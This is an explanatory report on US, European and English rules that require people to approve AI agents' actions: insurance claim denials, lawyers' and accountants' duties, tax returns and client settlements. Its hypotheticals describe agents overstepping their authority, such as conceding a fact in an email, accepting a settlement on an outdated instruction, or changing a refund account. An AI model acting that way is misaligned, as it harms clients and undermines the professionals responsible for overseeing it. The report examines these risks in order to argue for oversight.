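The objection about speed has some merit for claims that the AI would refuse or reduce, but not for those it would pay in full. Passmore's point about errors is a reason to have AI check claims, which the bill allowed. Saunders reported that Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, wanted insurers to disclose their use of AI, submit to audits and employ someone who understood the system, but left legislators to decide whether a person must make each denial.

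The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on March 5, 2026. It died in the Senate Rules Committee on March 13, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

### Health insurance laws

State laws on health claims mostly concern *medical necessity*, meaning whether a patient needs a treatment. An insurer may decide this after the treatment or beforehand, when a doctor requests *prior authorization*. Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), joining California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland.

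| Rule | In force at the end of 2026? | Decision that needs a person | Who must make or review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Yes, since January 2025 | Denying, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | A licensed physician or other clinician competent in the medical issue |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, since July 2026 | Denying a claim or prior authorization on medical grounds | A licensed physician, using independent judgment |
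| Washington SB 5395 | Yes, since June 2026 | Denying prior authorization on medical grounds | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Yes, since July 2026 | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorization request | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Yes, since July 2026 | Paying for a cheaper service than the one billed, on AI's recommendation | A health care professional who reviews the medical record |
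| Colorado HB 1139 | No, from January 2027 | Denying care on medical grounds | A qualified professional |
| Georgia SB 444 | No, from January 2027 | Denying coverage of care | A licensed health care provider |
| Utah SB 319 | No, from January 2027 | Denying prior authorization | A health care professional, using independent judgment |
| Illinois SB 3114 | No, from January 2028 | Paying for a cheaper service than the one billed | A human reviewer |

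Alabama's law, in force since October 2026, requires insurers using AI to base prior authorization decisions on the patient's own medical history and to certify each year that they monitor the AI for accuracy. Maryland now requires insurers to report their denials every quarter and disclose whether software helped to make them. The state's insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp increase in denials, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Such an investigation could expose a careless reviewer, which a signature requirement would not.

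How much each law protects patients depends on its wording. If a law forbids AI only as the "sole basis" for a denial, an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick click made the decision partly human. Arizona and Utah require independent judgment, and it is harder to argue that a quick click meets that standard. Washington's and Iowa's rules on denials apply to prior authorization, so they don't protect a patient whose insurer refuses to pay after treatment.

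KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that many of the laws also leave out denials that aren't based on medical necessity. If an insurer says that a plan excludes a treatment altogether, it may not need a clinician to review the denial. That can be reasonable, since doctors have no special expertise in reading exclusions. But an AI agent that chooses the reason for a denial may also determine whether anyone reviews it. A person should therefore confirm that a denial is really administrative before it is issued without a clinician's review.

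### Homeowner and auto claims

The laws in the table don't help the homeowner with the damaged roof. A New Jersey bill, A5494, would let AI help with homeowner, auto and flood claims but require a person to make any final denial. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $5,000, according to *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026).

For now, these claimants rely mainly on rules that states wrote before insurers used AI agents. Most states prohibit insurers from refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation, whether a person or software carries it out. Many also license adjusters. Florida and Texas license adjusters who work for an insurer, while California and New York generally license only independent ones. Licensing laws don't usually require a licensed person to approve each denial.

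Some states have made an exception for automated claims on phones and other portable electronics. Following an NAIC guideline, they let a preprogrammed system calculate and resolve a claim if a licensed adjuster has certified that the system complies with the law. The adjuster approves the system once instead of approving every claim. This suits phones much better than roofs, because software can look up the value of a $400 phone, but an agent has to judge a roof's condition from photographs. A single certification also works only for a fixed program, so an insurer that used a language model would need a new one after each significant update.

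The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, which covers every kind of insurance that states regulate, doesn't require that a person make the decision to deny a claim. It reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, and it asks them to keep written controls and answer regulators' questions. The bulletin isn't a model law or regulation. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to a map from the NAIC (2026).

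The NAIC's draft questionnaire, which twelve states tested in 2026, gives regulators a way to find out how these controls work in practice. Imsirovic told them that the level of approval should depend on the action, since looking up information is different from changing coverage or issuing a payment. He also suggested asking for an example of a person challenging an AI system's result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a better test than reading an insurer's policy on these controls, because reviewers who have never disagreed with the AI aren't reviewing its work unless the system is remarkably accurate.

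### Federal law

Most Americans with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act, or ERISA, exempts these plans from most state insurance laws and would probably override state rules on AI in their claims, according to KFF. Federal law instead requires a "full and fair" review. For an appeal that involves medical judgment, the plan must consult a health care professional, and someone other than the original decision maker must decide. Federal law has no comparable requirement for the first denial, so an Arizona employee in one of these plans may have less protection than a neighbor who bought insurance directly.

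Legal claims against a plan are also hard to pursue. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, points to ERISA's limited remedies and its effect on state law. The Labor Department has acted on patients' behalf, however. KFF describes the department's case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without individual medical review. The settlement created a fund for patients.

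In Medicare Advantage, the government program through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The insurer can't rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. In Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, only a person with appropriate expertise may decide to deny a service.

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override them by itself. Cassel made a similar argument for her Florida bill, based on a 1945 federal law that leaves insurance regulation largely to the states. Congress could still override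 state AI laws, and a Senate draft would do so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft's effect on claims would depend on whether the final text exempted insurance rules.

### Article 22 in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right would normally apply to an automated denial of a homeowner's claim, but it would not apply to a company's claim for its own warehouse, because the regulation protects individuals.

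An insurer may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the claimant can present their side, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits. An insurer can therefore sometimes deny a claim automatically and involve a person afterwards, which Florida's bill would not have allowed.

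German law makes the same distinction between payments and denials that American lawmakers do. Germany's data protection act lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the decision grants the claimant's request. The act also allows automated decisions that apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but a claimant who doesn't receive the full amount can ask for a person to intervene.

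Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to a decision that a person has signed. European regulators' guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation could count as the decision if adjusters almost always follow it.

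Britain has loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if the person affected can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

### Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a case

Imsirovic told the American regulators that a meaningful review requires enough information, time and authority to question the result. A well-known example of too little time is the health insurer Cigna's use of its PxDx system, which compared the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that didn't match Cigna's list. A Cigna doctor then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

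Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it didn't deny anyone care because it reviewed bills after treatment. A law limited to prior authorization wouldn't cover such a system, and one that defines AI narrowly might not either. A rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing, because Cigna's doctors were already signing, but Arizona requires individual review, which would be much harder to complete in 1.2 seconds.

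Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for denied benefits but let them amend it and allowed other parts of the case to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx denials, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients who receive a denial may not know whether software produced it, which is a good argument for requiring insurers to tell them.

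The case has reached the stage where the plaintiffs ask to represent a larger class of patients. The plaintiffs' brief was due on October 29, 2026, and Cigna's response is due on January 11, 2027, under the schedule in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by lawyers for both sides. The court had set trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

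The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, concerns reviewers' authority. UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a STAT investigation that reported that managers set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the software's estimate. If that goal applied to each patient, an employee could depart from a 20-day estimate by less than five hours. A goal for the average would leave more room in individual cases. The original complaint alleged that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the software's estimates, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

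UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict is only a guide. Its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies wrongdoing and stresses that the court has dismissed most of the claims and has not certified a class. Two federal inspector general reports in June 2026 found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health denied requests for care after a hospital stay at higher rates than their peers. Becker's reports in *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian* that both flagged naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. High denial rates are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish that employees deferred to the software.

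In February 2025, the court let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The plaintiffs argue that their plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians and didn't mention AI. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents about the system. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026, for the plaintiffs to seek class certification and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. A win for the plaintiffs might do little for future patients, because the surviving claims depend on what the plan documents promised, and an insurer may be able to rewrite those documents.

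## What may lawyers and accountants delegate to an AI agent?

The rules for lawyers and accountants mostly hold a licensed professional responsible for the work and let that person decide how much of it to do personally, whereas insurance laws increasingly list the decisions that a human must make. A law firm can therefore delegate a good deal of work to an AI agent, but a lawyer should also approve the result before some acts, such as filing a document in court.

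### Five rules for lawyers

Each American state has its own conduct rules for lawyers, and most follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules closely. A lawyer who breaks their state's rules can lose the right to practice.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, and a comment to the rule tells lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) illustrates the duty with an invented junior associate who gives sensitive client information to a new research tool without looking into its limits, accepts the cases it finds, and makes only minor edits to the motion it drafts. Her conduct raises a competence problem even though a partner still has to review the motion.

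Under rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a court and must correct a significant one after discovering it. A lawyer who unknowingly files a citation to a case that an AI invented has probably not broken this rule yet, although failing to check the citation may well breach the duty of competence.

Under Rule 5.1, managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's other lawyers act as the rules require. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to nonlawyer assistants, including outside contractors. Supervisors are also responsible for an assistant's misconduct if they learn of it in time to limit the harm and do nothing. If software counts as an assistant, a lawyer who sees in an agent's log that it sent a client's file to the wrong address can't wait for the monthly audit to deal with it.

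Rule 5.5 forbids practicing law without a license or helping anyone else to do so. An agent has no license, so a firm that lets an agent advise clients without a lawyer's supervision risks breaking this rule. A joint opinion of the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations suggests that a lawyer who allows this may be helping the agent's programmer practice law illegally.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

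The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied its rules to generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and how it fails, and how closely they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to reread every contract. But lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's judgment.

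The committee wrote Opinion 512 before many firms used agents, and it concentrated on checking text. A wrong summary does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent's mistaken email may reach its recipient before anyone checks it. Some later writers overstate the opinion's requirements. Filevine claims in the National Law Review that, under Opinion 512, a lawyer who can't explain how a tool reached its output can't meaningfully supervise it. That standard is much higher than the reasonable understanding the opinion requires. Taken literally, it would rule out most language models, because even their developers can explain only part of how a model arrives at an answer.

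### What three state bars require of agents

California has the strictest guidance. In a letter of August 22, the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar to consider new guidance on AI agents. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". They must not let AI file documents autonomously or communicate with a court. They also must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review.

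The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* compares AI to a nonlawyer assistant, whose mistakes a supervising lawyer may have to answer for. Its list of best practices for agents begins with "a documented human review checkpoint before any action is taken". The next two items advise lawyers to define in writing what an agent may do autonomously and to audit its logs for unauthorized actions. The first item is hard to reconcile with the second, because an agent that must stop before every action does nothing autonomously. Perhaps a lawyer's written permission for a type of task can serve as the checkpoint, but the Alabama bar doesn't say so. It also doesn't specify that the human reviewer must be a lawyer.

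The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) deals with client intake. Suppose a firm tells an agent to turn inquiries into clients, and the agent sends someone an engagement letter without consulting a lawyer. The recipient may reasonably conclude that the firm now represents them, and in Oregon that reasonable belief can create an attorney-client relationship. The firm would then owe duties to a client without knowing it. The Oregon bar thinks it "would be prudent" for a lawyer to approve a chatbot's autonomous actions. Trained staff may do some of the follow-up, such as checking whether a conversation has created an attorney-client relationship.

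According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the Oregon opinion applies rule 5.3 by having lawyers supervise the service provider instead of treating the agent itself as an assistant. The duty stays with the lawyer, who has to investigate the provider, its security and the third-party software it relies on. The Oregon bar also wants lawyers to review the chatbot's communications. Vetting the provider wouldn't reveal, for example, that its agent had promised someone a $50,000 recovery.

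In a footnote to its guidance, California's ethics committee instead bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on rule 1.1, which requires competence, and reserves rule 5.3 for the people who use them. The choice of rule can affect discipline, because a lawyer breaks California's version of rule 1.1 only through intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated failures. A lawyer whose agent makes one ordinary mistake may therefore face a malpractice claim without having broken the rule.

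None of the three documents binds lawyers the way a rule does. Disciplinary authorities can't punish a lawyer merely for skipping a best practice, though they may cite the practice as evidence of what reasonable supervision involves. The same is true of the New York State Bar Association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31. A committee of the New York City Bar, a separate association, wants a national AI framework in the Model Rules themselves, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

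### California's new statute and unfinished rule comments

California lawyers will have a binding statute before they have new rule comments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys must also take reasonable steps to verify AI output and disclose their use of AI to the court for all documents they submit.

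Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) criticizes the legislature for not defining "delegate". Carolino quotes the law firm Holland & Knight's view that AI can still help with research, drafting and correspondence while attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment behind them. On that reading, a lawyer may have an agent write a draft, then study it and decide whether to file it, but letting the agent decide what to concede would probably be delegating the practice of law.

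Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* (2026) describes the statute as largely duplicating existing ethics duties. The statute goes further on citations, because an attorney responsible for a court paper must have personally verified every citation in it, whether it came from AI, a paralegal or an old brief. Someone who files an unchecked citation breaks this requirement even if they don't know that anything is wrong, whereas a violation of rule 3.3 requires knowledge.

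The proposed rule comments have moved more slowly. The first draft, quoted in Dent's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026), would have had lawyers "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. After a first round of public comment, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced this in June with professional judgment "regarding all aspects" of a lawyer's use of technology. Comment on the June version closed on August 6, but the proposals are open for comment again until January 12, 2027, according to the State Bar's *Public Comment* page. Any change then takes effect only if the state Supreme Court adopts it, as the State Bar of California (2026) noted in May. Even adopted comments would only guide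 how courts and lawyers read the rules, because California doesn't treat comments as part of them.

| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | What a lawyer should do before an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Match the checking to the tool and the task |
| California guidance | Advisory, interpreting binding rules | Approve every court filing, and review what leaves the firm |
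| California rule comments | Proposed, open for comment | In the June draft, exercise judgment over all aspects of use |
| California SB 574 | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Personally verify every citation in a court paper |
| Alabama guidance | Advisory best practices | Have a person review the action and document it |
| Oregon opinion | Advisory, though following it in good faith can help a lawyer facing discipline | Approve a chatbot's autonomous actions, as a matter of prudence |

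### Reviewing every action or setting limits in advance

Stephens (2026) argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that strict review could make legal agents "economically unviable". An agent told to answer an opposing brief may search, reject sources and revise its draft many times before a lawyer sees anything. He says a lawyer who had to retrace each step would be redoing the work by hand, while one who checked only the final document might miss an error made along the way. He was criticizing the first California draft, but the same objection could be raised against "all aspects" in the June draft. Stephens works for Steno, which sells technology to litigators, so he has a commercial interest in lighter review.

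The arithmetic supports his view of intermediate steps. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to write a brief that would take an associate 12 hours. A lawyer who spends two minutes checking each step needs 10 hours, which saves the firm only two. Reading the finished brief for an hour and spending five minutes on each of its 40 citations takes four hours and 20 minutes.

Filevine, which has a similar commercial interest, proposes instead to put the human "at the helm". Lawyers decide beforehand what an agent may do, keep a log of its reasoning, and audit the log instead of checking everything as it happens. Filevine would still have a person release outgoing emails, so the two camps disagree more about what an agent does inside the firm than about acts that reach outsiders.

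*Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, by the Los Angeles lawyer Morris (2026), takes a middle position. It proposes that California require lawyers to exercise judgment over the "material" aspects of AI use. The amount of review would depend on the importance of the task, the system's autonomy, how easily a lawyer can trace its sources, whether the result leaves the firm, and whether anyone can reverse it. A person would approve filings, advice, important outside messages and irreversible acts beforehand. Firms already supervise junior lawyers in much the same way, but people could dispute what counts as "material" after something has gone wrong.

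A finished document also may not show what an agent left out. Filevine gives the example of an agent that misapplies a privilege filter and excludes a key document from the set a firm gives to the other side. A lawyer reading the remaining documents will see nothing wrong.

If an agent makes this kind of mistake often, an audit can catch it while the firm can still correct it. Suppose an agent has excluded 2,000 documents, 3 percent of them wrongly, and a lawyer checks 100 at random. The lawyer has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), and can then have the agent redo the whole set. If only one document is wrong, the same audit has a 5 percent chance of finding it, so audits are a poor defense against a single error that does immediate damage.

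### A calendar entry, a court filing and a concession

Suppose an agent reads a court order and adds the reply deadline to the firm's calendar. Read literally, California's guidance requires a lawyer to approve the entry because it is an output. Alabama's guidance would place a human checkpoint before the entry, since the state bar lists calendaring a deadline as an example of what an agent might do. Filevine would let an agent do basic scheduling without approval.

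Filevine is right about most entries but not about legal deadlines. If an agent makes 1,000 entries a month, checking each for one minute takes nearly 17 hours. If 50 of those are legal deadlines, a person can compare each with the order or statute behind it for five minutes and finish in just over four hours. A monthly audit isn't enough for deadlines, because a reply due in 14 days could be late before anyone looks. The agent should enter a new deadline immediately and mark it as unconfirmed, since an unchecked date is safer than no date. Moving or deleting an existing deadline should wait for a person's approval, because a mistake removes a warning the firm already had.

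For a court filing, approval beforehand is better than a later audit, because the lawyer makes promises to the court by presenting the paper and an audit can't undo them. Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, the attorney certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a proper basis and the facts have or are likely to have evidentiary support. In federal court, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed by the lawyer if the lawyer authorized it and it bears the lawyer's name. A firm that gives an agent this login and a general instruction to file risks a dispute over whether the lawyer signed a paper that no lawyer had read.

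Approval helps only if the approver checks the document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited, six of which ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A lawyer who first sees a brief with 40 citations at 11:30 p.m. must either sign it unchecked or miss a midnight deadline, so an agent should deliver it well before then.

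An email to the other side looks less formal but can do as much harm. Suppose a packaging supplier is suing a customer that refused to pay for a late delivery. The customer's lawyers email the supplier's law firm, asking to move a deposition to Thursday. They add that they assume the supplier no longer disputes that the boxes arrived on March 3, two days late. The law firm's AI agent replies, "Agreed, Thursday works." The agent was accepting only the new date, but the customer can argue that the supplier has conceded the delay, and a court may admit the email as evidence.

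Limiting the agent to scheduling emails wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would have classified this one as scheduling. Ordinary software can't reliably detect a concession either, but it can hold every message to the other side's addresses for approval. The lawyer approving the reply needs to see the email it answers, since "Agreed" alone doesn't show what is being agreed to. The Alabama bar likewise advises lawyers never to delegate negotiation to AI, and some concessions also need the client's agreement under rule 1.2.

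### England's AI law firm and the Mazur case

English law reserves some legal work for authorized people and firms. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, this work includes conducting litigation, which covers issuing a claim. It is a crime to conduct litigation without being entitled to.

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had approved Garfield.Law, the first firm it had authorized to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a polite reminder to a small claims trial. The regulator examined how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval before taking a step. It may not propose case law, because the regulator saw a high risk of invented material. Named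 solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces.

A business owner can confirm that a customer hasn't paid an invoice, but may not notice that a claim names the wrong company in a corporate group. Garfield therefore needs its solicitors to check the legal work. At launch, a reminder letter cost about £2, but if a solicitor who costs the firm £60 an hour spends three minutes checking each letter, the check costs £3. The co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, said that he was checking every output at first and planned to move to samples. Sampling makes sense for reminders because the firm can send a correction, but a solicitor should check every claim form because it starts a lawsuit.

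A case about human employees then raised doubts about what lawyers may delegate. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a law firm pursued two people for unpaid fees, and they objected that the person running the claim had no practicing certificate. The High Court held in September 2025 that an unauthorized employee may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. Many English firms rely on such employees for large numbers of routine claims.

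The Court of Appeal reversed this in March 2026. It held that an unauthorized person may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorized individual if the authorized individual remains responsible for the tasks and properly directs, supervises and controls the work. The court accepted that some tasks will need approval beforehand while routine ones need less supervision, and left the details to regulators.

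The ruling was about what people may do, so it doesn't establish that a solicitor may delegate the same tasks to software. If courts extended the reasoning to AI agents, an English solicitor might be able to let an agent issue routine debt claims within set limits, which California's guidance would not allow. Until a court or the regulator settles the point, a solicitor has good reason to approve each claim before the agent issues it.

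### Accountants

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires its members to be competent, exercise due professional care, plan and supervise their work adequately, and gather enough relevant data to support their conclusions. The AICPA can expel members, but only state boards can take away an accountant's license, and many of them apply the AICPA's code or similar rules. The AICPA's tax standards, revised in 2024, allow members to use software, but members must exercise professional judgment in relying on it and remain responsible for the result. None of these rules requires an accountant to approve each of an agent's actions.

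Auditors face a stricter limit because they must be independent of the companies they audit. Suppose an accounting firm audits the packaging supplier and also uses an AI agent to help keep the supplier's books. The AICPA lets the firm propose journal entries, but the supplier's management has to approve them and take responsibility for the accounts. If the agent authorizes the supplier's payments, or moves $60,000 from repairs to equipment without management's approval, the firm is making management's decisions and then auditing them. A partner at the firm can't replace the client's approval by reviewing the entry. If the client is a public company, federal rules generally bar its auditor from keeping its books at all.

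### Tax returns and the taxpayer's signature

Lawyers, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (who hold a federal tax license) must follow Treasury Department Circular 230 when they practice before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It requires due diligence in preparing and filing returns. A practitioner who relies on another person's work is presumed to have been diligent if the practitioner used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person.

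An AI agent isn't a person, so a practitioner probably can't rely on this presumption for the agent's work and should be ready to show how it was checked. Practitioners may generally accept a client's information in good faith, but they must ask questions if it appears wrong or incomplete. Suppose a client reports 60,000 business miles in a year, and the agent notes in its log that this looks implausible. A practitioner who signs the return without reading the note will have trouble explaining why nobody asked the client about the mileage.

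Many paid preparers are largely outside Circular 230, because a federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the IRS had no authority to regulate people who only prepare returns. Under the tax code, a preparer who takes an unreasonable position that understates someone's tax can still owe $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater, and more if the conduct is willful or reckless. The signing preparer is the individual with primary responsibility for the return's accuracy, so a firm can't name its software as the signing preparer.

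The taxpayer has to approve the return too. Before a tax professional enters an individual taxpayer's PIN and files the return electronically, the taxpayer generally signs Form 8879. By signing, the taxpayer declares under penalties of perjury that they have examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The professional may sign the form with a computer program, but the program can't make the taxpayer's declaration. If a taxpayer's own AI assistant clicks through the signature screen, nobody has examined the return, much as nobody had read many of the robo-signed foreclosure affidavits.

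The IRS also requires the professional to get a new signature if, after the taxpayer signs, total income or adjusted gross income changes by more than $50, or the tax, withholding, refund or amount owed changes by more than $14. If an agent discovers $40 of missing interest that adds $9 to the tax, the firm can correct the return and file it without a new signature. If the missing interest is $300, the agent must stop until the taxpayer signs again.

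These limits don't protect the refund's destination. Form 8879 lists five amounts from the return, including the refund, but not the bank account that will receive it. An agent that misreads one digit of the account number, or accepts a forged client email with new bank details, can misdirect a $3,600 refund without changing any amount on the form. Tax firms should show taxpayers the account number at signing and prevent the agent from changing it afterwards.

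## Who can approve a settlement and the release of client money?

Only the client can approve a settlement, however experienced the lawyer is. Once the money arrives, a lawyer has to approve each payment from it, though in some states someone the lawyer directly supervises can do so instead.

### The client's decision

Model Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter" (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). A lawyer who thinks $100,000 is an excellent offer can't accept it for a client who would rather go to trial. An AI agent working for the lawyer has no more authority than the lawyer, so it can't send an acceptance on the lawyer's approval alone.

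Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to tell clients promptly about settlement offers. A comment in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* makes an exception if the client has already said the offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it. An agent that sorts a firm's email could easily cause a breach. If an insurer sends an $85,000 offer as an attachment and the agent files the message as routine, the client may never hear of it. The agent could also do harm by replying, because a counteroffer generally ends the original offer. If the agent asks for $110,000, the client may no longer be able to accept the $85,000.

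When a lawyer settles for several clients together, Rule 1.8(g) requires each client to give informed consent in writing and sign it. The lawyer must first disclose all the claims involved and each person's part in the settlement. Suppose an insurer offers $1 million to ten passengers hurt in a bus crash. An agent can draft the disclosure and track the signatures, but a passenger who hasn't signed isn't bound by the other nine signatures or by staying silent.

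The New York City Bar concluded that clients can't waive this right in advance, either by letting the lawyer decide or by agreeing to a majority vote, according to Hinshaw's *City of New York Bar Issues Formal Opinion*. In 2009 the American Law Institute, which drafts influential statements of the law, approved principles that would let a substantial majority bind the other clients under certain conditions. One passenger then couldn't block a deal the other nine need, but the nine could also give up the tenth's claim. Most jurisdictions that have considered the question agree with the New York City Bar.

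### Authorizing a range in advance

A client can approve settlement terms before an offer arrives. Under a comment to Rule 1.2 in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, the lawyer may rely on that approval unless circumstances change materially, and the client may revoke it at any time.

The client's authorization has to be fairly specific. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 760* (2003), written under an earlier version of the state's conduct rules, allows a client to give a lawyer a revocable power of attorney to settle the case and endorse the check. But the lawyer may settle only on terms the client has set or approves, after the two have discussed the merits. An engagement letter that lets a firm's AI agent accept "any reasonable offer" would not meet this requirement, because clients usually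 sign such letters before anyone knows what the case is worth.

Even a specific minimum settlement can leave a client with less than they need if a lien is larger than expected. Suppose a client injured in a car accident owes the firm 30 percent of any settlement plus $4,000 in costs, and a hospital has a $12,000 lien on the proceeds. The client receives 70 percent of the settlement minus $16,000, or $54,000 if the case settles for $100,000. A client who needs at least $50,000 should accept no less than about $94,300. But if the hospital's claim turns out to be $20,000, a $100,000 settlement leaves the client only $46,000, and an agent instructed to accept anything above $95,000 would still take it. The client should instead set the amount they want to take home, and software can recalculate the minimum settlement whenever a lien changes.

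Other terms are harder to express as a number. The insurer may want the client to keep the settlement secret, or to repay the insurer if another creditor claims part of the money. The case can also change while the offer stays the same. If a doctor now recommends surgery, the client's old minimum may be far too low.

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1229* concerns a lawyer who held a power of attorney from a client who had died. The insurer was still willing to settle, but the committee concluded that the lawyer had no authority to accept. An agent with a standing instruction could easily have accepted, because the insurer's emails might not reveal the death.

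An agent can draft offers and counteroffers within the client's range, but a lawyer should send each one, and only after checking that the authorization is still current, as bar guidance on AI and negotiation also suggests. The range only sets the least the client would accept, and an agent that treats that minimum as the goal may settle for $95,000 when the insurer would have paid $110,000.

### When an unauthorized acceptance still binds the client

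A lawyer who settles without the client's permission breaks Rule 1.2(a), but the settlement may still bind the client if the client's own conduct gave the lawyer apparent authority.

In *Robertson v. Alling*, a 2015 Arizona Supreme Court decision summarized by Justia, a group of clients had made a settlement offer that expired. According to LSD.Law, their lawyer believed he still had authority and emailed the same offer again, and the other side accepted. The court enforced the settlement because the lawyer had apparent authority. An AI agent working from an old instruction could make the same mistake.

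The District of Columbia gives clients more protection. Brenda Makins sued the District over losing her job, and her lawyer attended a court-ordered settlement conference without her. He shook hands on a deal for $99,000, but Makins refused to sign it because it didn't give her the job back. The lawyer testified that she had agreed to the deal by phone, which she denied (Nebeker, 2003, *Makins v. District of Columbia*). The trial court enforced the deal without deciding whether she had agreed.

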